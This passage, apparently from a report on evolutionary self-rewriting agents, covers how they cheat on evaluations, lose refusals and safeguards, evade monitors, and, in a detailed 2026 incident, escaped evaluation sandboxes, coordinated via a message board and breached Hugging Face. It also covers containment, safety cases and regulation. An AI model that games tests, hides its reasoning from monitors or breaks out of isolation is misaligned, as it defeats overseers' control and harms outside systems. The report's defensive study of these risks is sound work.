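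METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a fault in the test environment or used a method that the task did not allow. In some attempts, for example, it obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested using the same scaffold. The estimate depended heavily on how these attempts were counted:

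| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | not given |

None of the three rules measures what the model could have done honestly. Counting cheating as failure underrates a model that could have solved the task properly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust and adds that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve the post, though METR says their review did not change its conclusions.

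An evolutionary search should give no credit for an exploit, because any credit could make the exploiting program a parent of later variants. The choice of model that writes the edits also matters. A model that exploits a flaw in 1 of every 100 edits has a 95% chance of producing at least one exploit within about 300 variants, compared with about 3,000 variants for a model that does so in 1 of every 1,000 edits.

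### Losing safeguards without cheating

Programs selected for task success can lose a safeguard in two ways. Selection favors variants without the safeguard if it lowers the score. Suppose an agent asks for confirmation before it deletes files, and the benchmark treats an unanswered question as a failed task. A variant that never asks will score higher. A safeguard that doesn't affect the score can also be lost, because selection does nothing to protect it from accidental damage. If each edit has a 2% chance of breaking it, the chance that it still works after 50 edits is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%.

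Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, looked for this kind of decline, which they call *misevolution*, in four types of self-evolving agent. Each type changed a different part of itself, either its model's weights, its memory, its tools or its workflow. Most of these agents do not meet this report's narrower definition of an evolutionary agent. AFlow, the workflow system, comes closest because it searches for better scaffold code by testing it.

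For memory and workflow, the researchers tested the agents on requests to write harmful software, before and after evolution:

| What evolved | Refused before | Refused after | Harmful request succeeded before | Harmful request succeeded after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of a coding agent | 99.4% | 54.4% | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Workflow of a coding agent | 36.3% | 5.6% | 54.4% | 83.1% |

AFlow had 20 rounds to improve its results on ordinary programming exercises. Its best workflow made three attempts at each task and had a model combine them into one answer. It included nothing about safety. When the attempts differed, the final step tended to choose the more detailed one, which could be the more harmful one if the request was harmful.

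Making three attempts could explain most of the fall in refusals. If each attempt has a 36.3% chance of ending in refusal, and the system refuses only when all three do, it would refuse 4.8% of the time (0.363³), compared with the measured 5.6%. This estimate is rough because the attempts probably weren't independent, but it shows that a harmless-looking edit can remove most refusals without changing the model. Making several attempts and choosing the best is also one of the improvements that the Darwin Gödel Machine found.

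**Memory.** The coding agent in the table used Qwen3-Coder-480B and, over three rounds, condensed its experience on SWE-bench into written strategies. With those strategies in its prompt, its refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 45 percentage points. Adding an instruction to treat its memories as references instead of rules raised the rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original level.

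Another experiment simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds. Its behaviour was stable for about 50 rounds, then deteriorated sharply by round 60. Between those points, the agent granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to associate refunds with good ratings. The researchers also wrote 40 cases with an invented history of actions and ratings. Leading models often followed that history at the user's expense. These cases show that a misleading memory can cause harm, but they don't measure how often agents form one.

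All the models that updated their weights by training on data they had generated themselves became less safe, even when the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. The researchers ran one training method for 200 steps and tested the models every ten. Safety fell gradually, unlike the sudden change in the service agent. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

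**Tools.** Agents built on eight models first did a harmless task, during which they could create a tool, and then a similar task with a security risk. On average, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. This is weaker evidence of a decline in safety than the other results, because the published figures include no comparison with agents that could not reuse tools. The agents may simply write insecure code whether or not they reuse tools. In another test, agents prepared software from the internet for use as tools, and even the best model refused only 7.3% of the projects with hidden malicious code. This result has the same limitation.

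### Results with newer models

Later studies point in the same direction, though they measure different things. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna as personal assistants for a fictional user. In each of 48 sequences, an agent first did ordinary tasks and could edit its instructions, tools or memory procedures. The researchers then blocked further edits and tested its safety on new tasks. For example, an agent might learn to include full details in its replies and later send private information to someone who didn't need it.

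The evolved agents completed more tasks than agents that could not edit themselves, except in one comparison. In every combination of model and editable part, they also had safety failures that a judging model attributed to earlier edits, while the unedited agents stayed safe. The failure rates don't predict how often such problems arise in practice, because the researchers revised the tasks up to five times to find cases where the evolved agent failed and the unedited one didn't. The study does show that ordinary requests can lead to these failures, and comparing the paired agents makes it easier to identify the cause.

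*Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) tested 21 combinations of agent and evolution method. Evolution improved performance on useful tasks in 15 combinations and increased harm on malicious tasks in 17. Agents stored unsafe skills in all 21, but those skills later caused harm in only 15, because a stored skill has no effect until an agent retrieves and reuses it. The study deliberately exposed agents to malicious tasks, so it measures how unsafe methods persist more than how safeguards erode during normal work.

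### Signs and responses

| Failure | Typical signs | First response |
|---|---|---|
| The program relies on details of the test cases | A good score that collapses on new cases | Held-out tests |
| The program alters the test or its files | Many perfect scores at the same time | An evaluator and files that the program can't change |
| The program exploits the scoring rule | A sudden jump, a near-perfect score after few edits, or a very simple program | Reading the best programs and examining their output |
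| The agent loses a safeguard | Fewer refusals or requests for confirmation, or missing records | Repeated safety tests along the lineage |

These signs justify a closer look but don't prove an exploit. Real discoveries also cause sudden jumps, as happened when a circle-packing program first used a numerical optimizer.

**Held-out tests** catch exploits that depend on particular inputs. The networks that learned the alternating order of food and poison would have failed on a random order. But the program that always returned an empty list would have passed a held-out test on thousands of new lists if the scoring rule stayed the same. To catch that kind of exploit, the held-out test also needs a different way of judging the answers.

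**An evaluator that the agent can't edit** stops the simplest attacks on the test. Each program should also run separately with fresh copies of any files it needs, and a missing answer file should stop the run instead of producing a perfect score. These measures don't prevent a program from cheating through its own output, as AlphaEvolve's users and the Darwin Gödel Machine's researchers found.

**Reading the top programs** can reveal exploits that no automatic test anticipated. No one can read every program when a run produces tens of thousands, some over 1,000 lines long. Bäuerle and colleagues found that mathematicians mostly checked results visually, by looking at pictures of the mathematical objects and the graph of scores. They distrusted small gains that could come from chance or rounding error. A picture can show that two circles overlap, but not when the violation is in the ninth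 decimal place. For a self-rewriting agent, the edits along the winning lineage are a better place to start than the finished code, because a removed safeguard shows up there as deleted lines.

**Safety tests along the lineage** should start with the original agent as a baseline for later versions. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) does this by running the same safety benchmarks before and after agents evolve on harmless tasks. Testing only at the end wouldn't show which edit caused a decline, and the service agent's sudden change shows that a good result at round 50 doesn't guarantee one at round 60.

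Each test also needs enough cases. Shao and colleagues gave the service agent ten test questions every ten rounds. If an agent behaves unsafely 5% of the time, ten questions will miss the problem 60% of the time, while 100 questions will miss it less than 1% of the time. Adding cases won't help detect the loss of a safeguard that the tests don't cover. Developers should also compare each child with the original agent, not only with its parent. If the rule allows a drop of one percentage point per generation, safety can fall by 20 points in 20 generations without triggering an alarm.

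### When the detector becomes a target of selection

If every program that fails a check scores zero, the check becomes part of the evaluator, and selection favours any program that passes it, including those that cheat without being caught. Suppose 1 variant in 1,000 is an exploit and the check catches 99% of exploits. An undetected exploit then appears about once in 100,000 variants. The chance of finding one is 3% in a run of 3,000 variants, but 95% across 100 such runs. Error messages could make this happen sooner, because the language model can use them to see which version of the exploit failed.

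Programs can evolve to behave differently when they are being tested, as happened in an experiment by Charles Ofria that is included in Lehman and colleagues' collection. Ofria wanted to prevent mutations from making simulated organisms copy themselves faster. The system paused after each mutation, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and removed any mutant that was faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level at first and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the surviving organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received them.

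Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. This reduced the problem, but some organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could still benefit from the task afterwards. He finally succeeded by tracking copying speeds along each lineage in the normal environment and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors. Selection alone produced the organisms' behaviour, as they had no language model and no understanding of the test.

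A language model can make such behaviour easier to produce. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment, and OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to get another instance of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR was partly reassured that these problems were visible. It would be more worried if a later model showed far fewer of them, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

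Das and colleagues report that monitoring an agent's written reasoning can reduce unsafe behaviour with few false alarms, but this method has the same weakness. METR credits OpenAI with not training its models to make their reasoning look better, since such training would encourage them to hide their intentions. An evolutionary search that rejected every agent with suspicious reasoning would create a similar pressure, because agents that still behaved unsafely but no longer revealed it in their reasoning would survive along with those that had stopped.

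One defence is to keep some checks out of the search. An independent auditor can test the winner after the run, so the results don't affect which programs become parents. This works less well if the team reruns the search until a winner passes. Suppose 950 of 1,000 runs end in an exploit, as in the example at the start, and the audit catches 90% of exploits and never rejects a legitimate program. The audit will pass 95 exploits and 50 legitimate winners, so 66% of the approved programs will be exploits. If a winner fails, the team should therefore find and fix the flaw in the evaluator before searching again, and restart from a program stored before the exploit appeared.

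## Keeping a population of agents within its limits

An audit can reject a bad agent at the end of a run, but by then the agent and its relatives may have been running for weeks. An evolutionary search executes a lot of code that nobody has read, and a self-rewriting agent can usually run that code in a terminal. The operator therefore has to limit what the agents can access during the search and keep control of which ones reproduce.

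### Selection by a developer and by an environment

In AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine, the developers' software selects which programs become parents of new variants. A higher score improves a variant's chances of selection, and a variant the software never selects leaves no descendants.

When programs can copy themselves, selection happens even if nothing scores them. The programs that copy fastest or last longest become more common, whether or not anyone wants them to. Suppose every copy of program A duplicates itself daily, and every copy of program B does so every two days. If the population starts with one copy of each, after 20 days it has 1,048,576 copies of A and 1,024 of B. A makes up 99.9% of the population even if B is far more useful.

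In Tom Ray's Tierra, an artificial world inside a computer, programs competed for memory and processor time. According to *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems*, the first programs to spread were shorter ones that copied themselves faster, followed by parasites that needed other programs to reproduce.

Biologists make a similar distinction between domestic and feral animals. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* explains that an animal is domestic if people control its reproduction. House cats mostly choose their own mates, so they only partly qualify. Software can also fall in between, as when a company publishes an agent for anyone to copy and controls the first version but not the later ones.

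### The argument about evolvable AI

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned in PNAS that AI could move from human-controlled to uncontrolled selection. Their abstract, which The Living Library's *Evolvable AI* reproduces, defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution. Such evolution requires replication, variation, heredity (copies keep their parents' changes) and selection.

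The three call human-controlled selection a "breeder" scenario and uncontrolled selection an "ecosystem" scenario. Existing evolutionary coding agents are breeder systems. They warn that breeding could produce agents able to escape the breeder's control, and that selection would then favour selfish replication, and with it cheating, parasitism and deception.

They support this with several comparisons from biology, which the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* summarizes. Breeding farm animals for traits such as milk yield didn't make them harder to control, but selecting AI for cognitive ability might. Rabies manipulates its hosts without any intelligence, so an evolving AI could be dangerous long before it matched human abilities. AI could also evolve faster than organisms, because it can pass on what it learns and design its own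 improvements. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* adds a comparison with bacteria, which can pick up resistance genes from unrelated lineages. A language model could likewise find and adopt code that another system had developed.

Antibiotic resistance provides their most important comparison. A control that removes most of a population leaves behind the members best able to evade it. Suppose a security sweep removes 99% of ordinary rogue agents but only half of a rare evasive type:

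| | Ordinary agents | Evasive agents | Evasive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.01% |
| After one sweep | 10,000 | 50 | 0.5% |
| After two sweeps | 100 | 25 | 20% |
| After three sweeps | 1 | about 12 | about 93% |

The evasive type takes over, as the argument predicts, but the total population has fallen from a million to about 13. The population recovers only if the evasive agents more than double between sweeps. The three authors conclude that human control of AI reproduction must be "absolute and complete". The arithmetic supports a weaker requirement, that control remove agents faster than the most evasive ones multiply.

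### Objections to the evolutionary argument

**Computing is expensive.** Tierra's programs got their processor time free, while an escaped agent would have to pay for its computing or steal it. Its average number of successors is roughly

```
copies made per day × days before someone shuts it down
```

An agent that can afford a new server every ten days but survives for only five makes an average of 0.5 copies of itself, so its population dies out. If it learned to survive for twelve days, it would average 1.2 copies and the population would grow. Copying costs less for an agent whose scaffold calls a company's model over the internet, because the scaffold is only a few files. But the copies will all stop working once the company closes the account. An agent that runs on downloadable weights doesn't depend on an account, and the smaller its model, the cheaper each copy.

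**Developers choose what gets copied.** The PNAS paper presents the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards an ecosystem. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry correctly replies that people set the benchmarks that determine which of the system's agents reproduce, and that none of them reproduces in the wild.

The dispute is harder to settle for open-weight models and agent templates, which thousands of people copy and modify. The PNAS paper treats this as closer to ecology than to husbandry. Boudry compares it to the history of dogs and crops, which many breeders shaped through separate and often unconscious choices, and argues that varied preferences make it less likely that one selfish type will win. However, a user who copies a popular agent may know only that it is popular. Users are then selecting only for popularity, and the agent's other traits can change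 unnoticed.

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) point out that developers have to judge complex agents by their behaviour, which limits what they can learn about rare catastrophic failures.

**Software variants needn't compete.** An archive can store an old agent indefinitely at almost no cost, and a company can run two versions side by side. Program A in the earlier example became dominant without harming B. Competition starts when something runs out, such as processors, electricity or places in the next round. Müller and his co-authors expect any efficient self-replicator to eventually divert resources that people need. That follows if the replicator keeps growing, but whether it would is disputed.

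**Intelligence doesn't imply a wish to escape.** Boudry notes that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose a move, while a coding agent can run commands. He also expects that if agents escaped human control, the result would resemble the decades-long contest between computer viruses and the people who fight them, which neither side has won. Ordinary viruses don't redesign themselves as a language model could, although the defenders would have language models too.

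Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle to argue that society should plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. The declaration they quote is more modest and calls for "cost-effective measures" despite scientific uncertainty. Keeping copying under human control in an experiment easily meets that standard because it costs little. Boudry supports the same precaution. In *The Selfish Machine*, he and Simon Friederich agree that superintelligent AIs reproducing without supervision could be a grave danger. He and Müller's group mainly disagree about how near that danger is.

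### Experiments on self-copying

A 2026 study found that self-copying arose among random programs only 32 bytes long. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible programs of that length, far too many to try, so the result suggests that self-copying code doesn't have to be rare or complicated in a suitable environment. But the researchers supplied that environment, including the computer that ran the programs. Copying a 32-byte program is also far easier than moving a language model, whose weights can be hundreds of gigabytes.

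The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures the skills an AI system would need to replicate itself, such as obtaining computing power. Success rates on its tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. At the time, the institute still judged success in the real world unlikely.

One reason is that replication takes several steps, and an agent must succeed at all of them. If there were five steps and the agent had a 60% chance at each, it would complete all five only about 8% of the time (0.6⁵). Its chances would be better if it could retry failed steps, and worse if its failures attracted attention.

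Newer results are closer to real replication than separate skill tests. Müller and colleagues cite a 2025 preprint in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and a 2026 preprint in which language models broke into computers and copied themselves onto them. Müller and colleagues say the copying did not result from evolution but could allow an uncontrolled ecosystem to develop.

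To sustain a population, the copies would also have to keep finding their own computing power, replace any that defenders removed, and pass useful changes on to later generations. Neither the random programs nor the institute's tests show this.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to the independent analysis by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

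This was a population of agents but not an evolutionary search, because the software that graded the agents' answers didn't choose parents among them or produce altered children. Each agent worked on its own task in ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well models can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, and some from GPT-5.6 Sol.

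OpenAI traces the events back to May:

| Date in 2026 | What agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Began leaving notes for each other on a shared server that supplied software packages | No response reported |
| 26 May | Had reached the internet through the server | A team noticed messages and forbidden internet access around this time |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the server | Investigated an alert, but advised that the evaluation could continue |
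| 4–5 July | Made so many requests that the server failed | Took the server offline and removed the shared password from new runs |
| 7–9 July | Built a new message board and reached the internet again | Resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |
| 10–13 July | Used leaked passwords and security flaws to enter Hugging Face's systems | Did not detect the attack |
| 19–20 July | Regained administrator access in a separate run | Followed up a new alert, found the link to Hugging Face and stopped the evaluation |

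Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses the missed warnings. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a quicker response, and says the leaders responsible for incidents didn't understand the message board's significance in early July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July. They therefore provide an independent check on the attack itself, but the account of the earlier warnings and the later shutdown depends on OpenAI.

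#### Why the agents did it

OpenAI says the agents were looking for the solutions to their tasks, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. Removing published answers wouldn't stop an agent that was investigating the scorer.

Tasks that no model had ever solved made the problem worse. They were 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks but 93% of those discussed on the message board, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task. Agents also used the board more when they had more time to reason. An evolutionary search could create similar conditions, since it may spend thousands of attempts on a problem that nobody knows how to solve.

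Training had also rewarded some of this behaviour. In one task, an agent that had to recreate a hidden program found a way to read the original and copied it. It received a positive reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that cheating and probing of the surrounding systems both increased during training runs that contributed to the research model.

The incident gives each side of the evolvable-AI debate some support. People controlled both the rewards and the creation of the agents, as Boudry says of current AI. The agents still escaped their limits, without uncontrolled evolution and without needing a drive to dominate. This supports the warning in the PNAS paper that greater ability can weaken a breeder's control.

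### Limits to set before a run

**Isolation.** Zhang and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents in *sandboxes*, environments that restrict what a program can reach, and put a time limit on each run. They let the agents modify only their own Python code, and only to improve benchmark scores. Sakana AI says the work had human supervision and strict limits on web access.

OpenAI's agents were in sandboxes too, but those sandboxes all connected to the package server, which could reach the internet. An operator has to check both the sandbox and every service the agents can use. OpenAI now requires virtual machines for high-risk code, with one set of network controls around each machine and an independent set around the whole cluster.

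The second set is valuable when there are many agents. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of getting through one barrier. With 1,200 agents, at least one is almost certain to get through. If a second barrier has the same failure rate and fails independently, the chance that at least one agent gets through both is about 11%. A flaw common to both barriers would remove most of the benefit.

Isolation slows research, since agents can't look up documentation or install new packages, and staff must prepare everything in advance. It also doesn't protect against a harmful program that wins the search and is then legitimately released from the sandbox.

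**Least access.** Each agent should have access only to the files and services its task requires, and its own password that expires when the run ends. OpenAI had given its agents a shared password for the package server, and they didn't need to exploit any flaw to build the first message board. Separate accounts would have made it easier to block the messages and identify which agent wrote them.

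Narrow permissions require more administration and limit useful sharing between agents. Group-Evolving Agents improved faster because they could read each other's records. An operator can keep much of this benefit by having the search software pass approved records between agents instead of letting them write directly to a common space. Narrow permissions won't help if an unknown flaw gives an agent more access than the operator intended.

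**Caps on copies and spending.** Software outside the agents should limit the number of running copies, the total number of children, the time per task and the budget. With a limit of 50 agents at $2 an hour each, a fault that starts new agents endlessly can't cost more than $100 an hour. A cap may end a search just before a breakthrough. The software also can't count copies on other people's machines, and even within the cap, a few dozen agents may be enough to do serious harm.

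**Instructions.** In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI gave its models the scaffold and instructions from its commercial coding product, which encourage them to stay within bounds. Their tendency to attack systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. Adding such instructions takes very little effort, but OpenAI was testing its own models. A self-rewriting agent might also delete the instructions, so they should be in a part of the prompt that it can't edit.

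### Records, monitoring and approval

A lineage record should contain each agent's parent, the exact edit, the versions of the model and evaluator, and all test results. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) call for developers of high-impact agents to keep similar records for prompts, memories, tools, model adjustments and deployment settings. These records are easy to store but slow to review. At five minutes per edit, a reviewer could read the 80 edits from a Darwin Gödel Machine run in under seven hours, but 10,000 edits would take more than 800 hours.

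Lineage records can also miss how a behaviour spreads. OpenAI's agents learned from messages left by unrelated agents, and lineage records wouldn't show that. The operator also needs a log of what each agent read and wrote, stored on a system the agents can't alter.

OpenAI has expanded the automatic monitoring of its models' written reasoning and actions. It says the current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but this was a retrospective test on an incident the designers had already studied. Detection alone wouldn't have been enough, because staff had investigated the June alert and let the evaluation continue.

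OpenAI's new rule addresses that failure: staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. How much this disrupts work depends on the number of false alarms. If the monitor wrongly flagged 1 run in 1,000, a company with 20,000 runs a day would have 20 interruptions a day. Monitoring also becomes less reliable if selection favours agents that hide their reasoning.

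Human approval is most useful when an agent is about to be used outside the experiment. The Darwin Gödel Machine adds working children to its archive automatically, which is reasonable while they stay in a sandbox. A person should decide whether a child may replace the version that handles real users' files. The reviewer should compare the child with the last approved version, not just its parent.

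Rana and Singh also propose "signed and revocable" variants. Each approved agent would carry a digital signature, the computer would run only signed agents, and the operator could later cancel a signature. Agents must not be able to obtain the signing key. During the July events, agents obtained a signing key for the package server and used it to give themselves administrator access. Approval also delays each update, and tired reviewers may accept changes without reading them properly.

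### Shutdown and rollback

Stopping a large population of agents requires a complete list of what is running. OpenAI began shutting down the evaluation on 20 July. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the research model's family had stopped, but on 29 July they found another version still running. OpenAI is now building tools that can stop every evaluation of a given type or every run that uses a given kind of agent.

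An operator can test in advance whether it can stop all its agents by starting harmless ones on every system a real run would use, giving the stop order, and counting how many are still running after a minute. The test should also cover a failed network connection and an unavailable staff member. Each drill interrupts other work, and success doesn't show that the operator could stop copies on outside computers.

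*Rollback* means returning to an earlier version after something goes wrong. Restoring an agent's code isn't enough if its environment has changed. On 19 July, agents using a different unreleased model regained administrator access with keys and code that earlier agents had left on the package server. A clean agent in the same environment could have done the same. OpenAI had to rebuild machines and storage, remove accounts the agents had created, and restrict access to the model's weights.

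A full rollback therefore restores the agent, its memory and the machines from a trusted copy, and replaces every password the agents could have seen. With daily copies, it loses up to a day of legitimate work. If the problem started earlier than anyone realized, the trusted copy may contain it too. The research model had trained while the first message board was active, so restoring only the servers would have left whatever it had learned there in its weights. A rollback also can't recover information that has already been taken, such as the four private code repositories the agents had downloaded from Hugging Face.

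### Safety cases before training

All these limits depend on assumptions, for example that a server has no route to the internet. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers prepare *safety cases* before training runs. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. Engineers already write them for nuclear plants and railways.

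For a self-rewriting agent, one part might look like this:

```
Claim:       no agent can send data outside the experiment
Argument:    two independent barriers block every route
Evidence:    a list of all connected services
             results of attempts to break through each barrier
Assumption:  the barriers share no software or passwords
Stop if:     any agent reaches an outside address
             anyone adds a service that the tests did not cover
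```

Before resuming evaluations on 7 July, OpenAI would have had to explain in such a document why agents couldn't take over the package server again. It had fixed the known flaw, but the agents soon found another. A careful reviewer might have asked what would happen if there were a second flaw, which would have been more useful than asking whether the first was fixed.

Preparing the case before training matters because an agent can cause harm long before release. OpenAI's agents caused harm during training and internal tests, which lacked the safeguards used for its commercial products. Preparing the case takes expert time and delays the start of training, and small research groups may find it hard to provide the evidence. An operator could reduce this burden by requiring a full case only for riskier runs.

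Rana and Singh's proposed risk assessment covers five properties: whether agents can create new instances, whether their changes persist, how they vary, what selects among them, and which outside systems they can reach. The Darwin Gödel Machine has heritable changes, variation and selection, but its developers control the copying and restrict outside access. Counting only these properties would exaggerate the system's risk, so the assessment should also record who controls each one.

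A self-rewriting agent can invalidate its own safety case during a run. For example, the safety case may assume that the agent has no tool for contacting other machines, and an edit may then add one. The software that accepts new children should therefore check the assumptions it can test and stop the run when one fails, although these checks will miss any danger that nobody thought to include in the safety case.

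## What companies and governments require

Few laws require the limits described in the previous section. Most rules for advanced AI apply to models, and many are stricter for models trained with more compute. But a self-rewriting agent can improve a lot without further training. The Darwin Gödel Machine went from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench with the same model weights, so a rule based on training compute would have treated its first and last versions the same.

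### A scaffold change under EU law

Suppose a company in Lyon licenses a language model from a large developer and sells a coding agent built around it. After release, the company has the agent rewrite its own scaffold for two weeks, then ships the best version to its customers. The new version solves far more tasks, but the model's weights haven't changed.

The EU's AI Act has one set of rules for general-purpose models and another for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and its provider must evaluate the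 model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy for capability. Its guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

A company that modifies someone else's model can become the provider of a new one. According to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, this happens when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission assumes such a change if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If a company can't estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes crossing this threshold as exceptional.

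The Lyon company did no training, so it is not the provider of a new model. Even if the computing used in its search were counted, it would hardly matter. The Darwin Gödel Machine's run, for example, cost about $22,000. If all of that bought tokens at $5 per million, and each token took 2 × 10¹¹ floating-point operations (FLOP), the run used about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a three-thousandth of the threshold for modifying a systemic-risk model.

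The answer is the same if the model's own developer improves the scaffold. The law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that the one-third test applies only to other companies. Anything the original provider does to the model after the start of its main training run is part of the same model's lifecycle. But the provider's existing duties continue, including keeping its technical documentation up to date. Providers of systemic-risk models that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also commit to updating their risk reports after material changes in capability, such as those that result from access to additional tools. This commitment comes closer to covering a better scaffold than any compute threshold does.

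#### Substantial modification

The Act's other test applies to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Before selling one, the provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, which shows that the system meets the legal requirements. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a later change as a *substantial modification* if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it affects the system's compliance. A change to the intended purpose can also qualify. An ordinary coding agent isn't on the Act's high-risk list, so the Lyon company's update is neither a new model nor a substantial modification.

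The result could be different if the company sold a self-rewriting agent for ranking applicants. The Act allows a system that keeps learning after release to change in ways its provider determined in advance and documented in the initial assessment. The provider's plan might let the agent rewrite the code that extracts skills from a CV, but forbid it from using new kinds of personal data and require every version to pass the same accuracy and discrimination tests.

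Evolutionary search is useful partly because it finds edits that nobody foresaw, so the plan can list limits and tests but not the edits themselves. It is unclear whether that would be specific enough. The EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) by CERRE, a Brussels think tank. The project had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. CERRE points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the initial assessment. A broad definition could cover almost any edit, while a narrow one might require a new assessment after every release.

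| Change to the scaffold | New model? | Substantial modification? | Who is responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Lyon company improves its coding agent | No | No | The company, mainly under general product and contract law |
| The model's developer improves its own coding agent | No | No | The developer, whose duties for the model continue |
| The Lyon company improves an applicant-ranking agent within an assessed plan | No | Probably not | The company, as provider of a high-risk system |
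| The same agent makes an unplanned change that affects compliance | No | Yes | The company, which must assess the system again |
| A customer turns the coding agent into an applicant filter | No | No, but the new purpose makes the system high-risk | The customer, as the new provider |

The agent can't be legally responsible for its own edits. If the Lyon company ships an agent that continues to rewrite itself on customers' computers, the company is the most likely to count as its provider because it designed that process. A customer who supplies a new benchmark and restarts the search has more control over the result, and it is unclear under the Act when responsibility passes to the customer.

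CERRE describes two harder cases. In the first, a hospital's risk-scoring system receives an update that its plan allows, but two other systems use its scores to advise on anaesthetics and set alarms. Those two systems could perform worse even though nobody changed them. A group of agents that exchange work has the same problem. In the second, a general assistant with new tools starts doing high-risk work on its own. Nobody chose that purpose, and there is no initial assessment to compare it with. CERRE considers the Act's rule on changes of purpose poorly suited to this case.

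The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine their providers a year later. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the main high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment's recitals on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, attribute this to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

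### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's systemic-risk threshold. This count includes operations used in later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. The strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

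These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A large developer that breaks the law can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

The Lyon company would not be a frontier developer under California law, because it trained no model. The model's developer must publish a transparency report before it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The law doesn't define that phrase precisely, so the developer could argue that a new scaffold leaves the model unmodified. The incident rules depend less on which part of the system changed. They cover some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get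 around monitoring, and an evolved scaffold could contribute to such a case as easily as new weights could.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final version closely follows California's law but requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. It also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The reporting deadline is useful when a system changes daily, because investigators have fewer later versions to rule out when they look for the one that failed.

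### Company thresholds for AI research

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have thresholds based on what AI does for research. The table uses their frameworks from April 2025 (OpenAI), September 2025 (Google DeepMind) and February 2026 (Anthropic).

| Company | Threshold | What crossing it triggers | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
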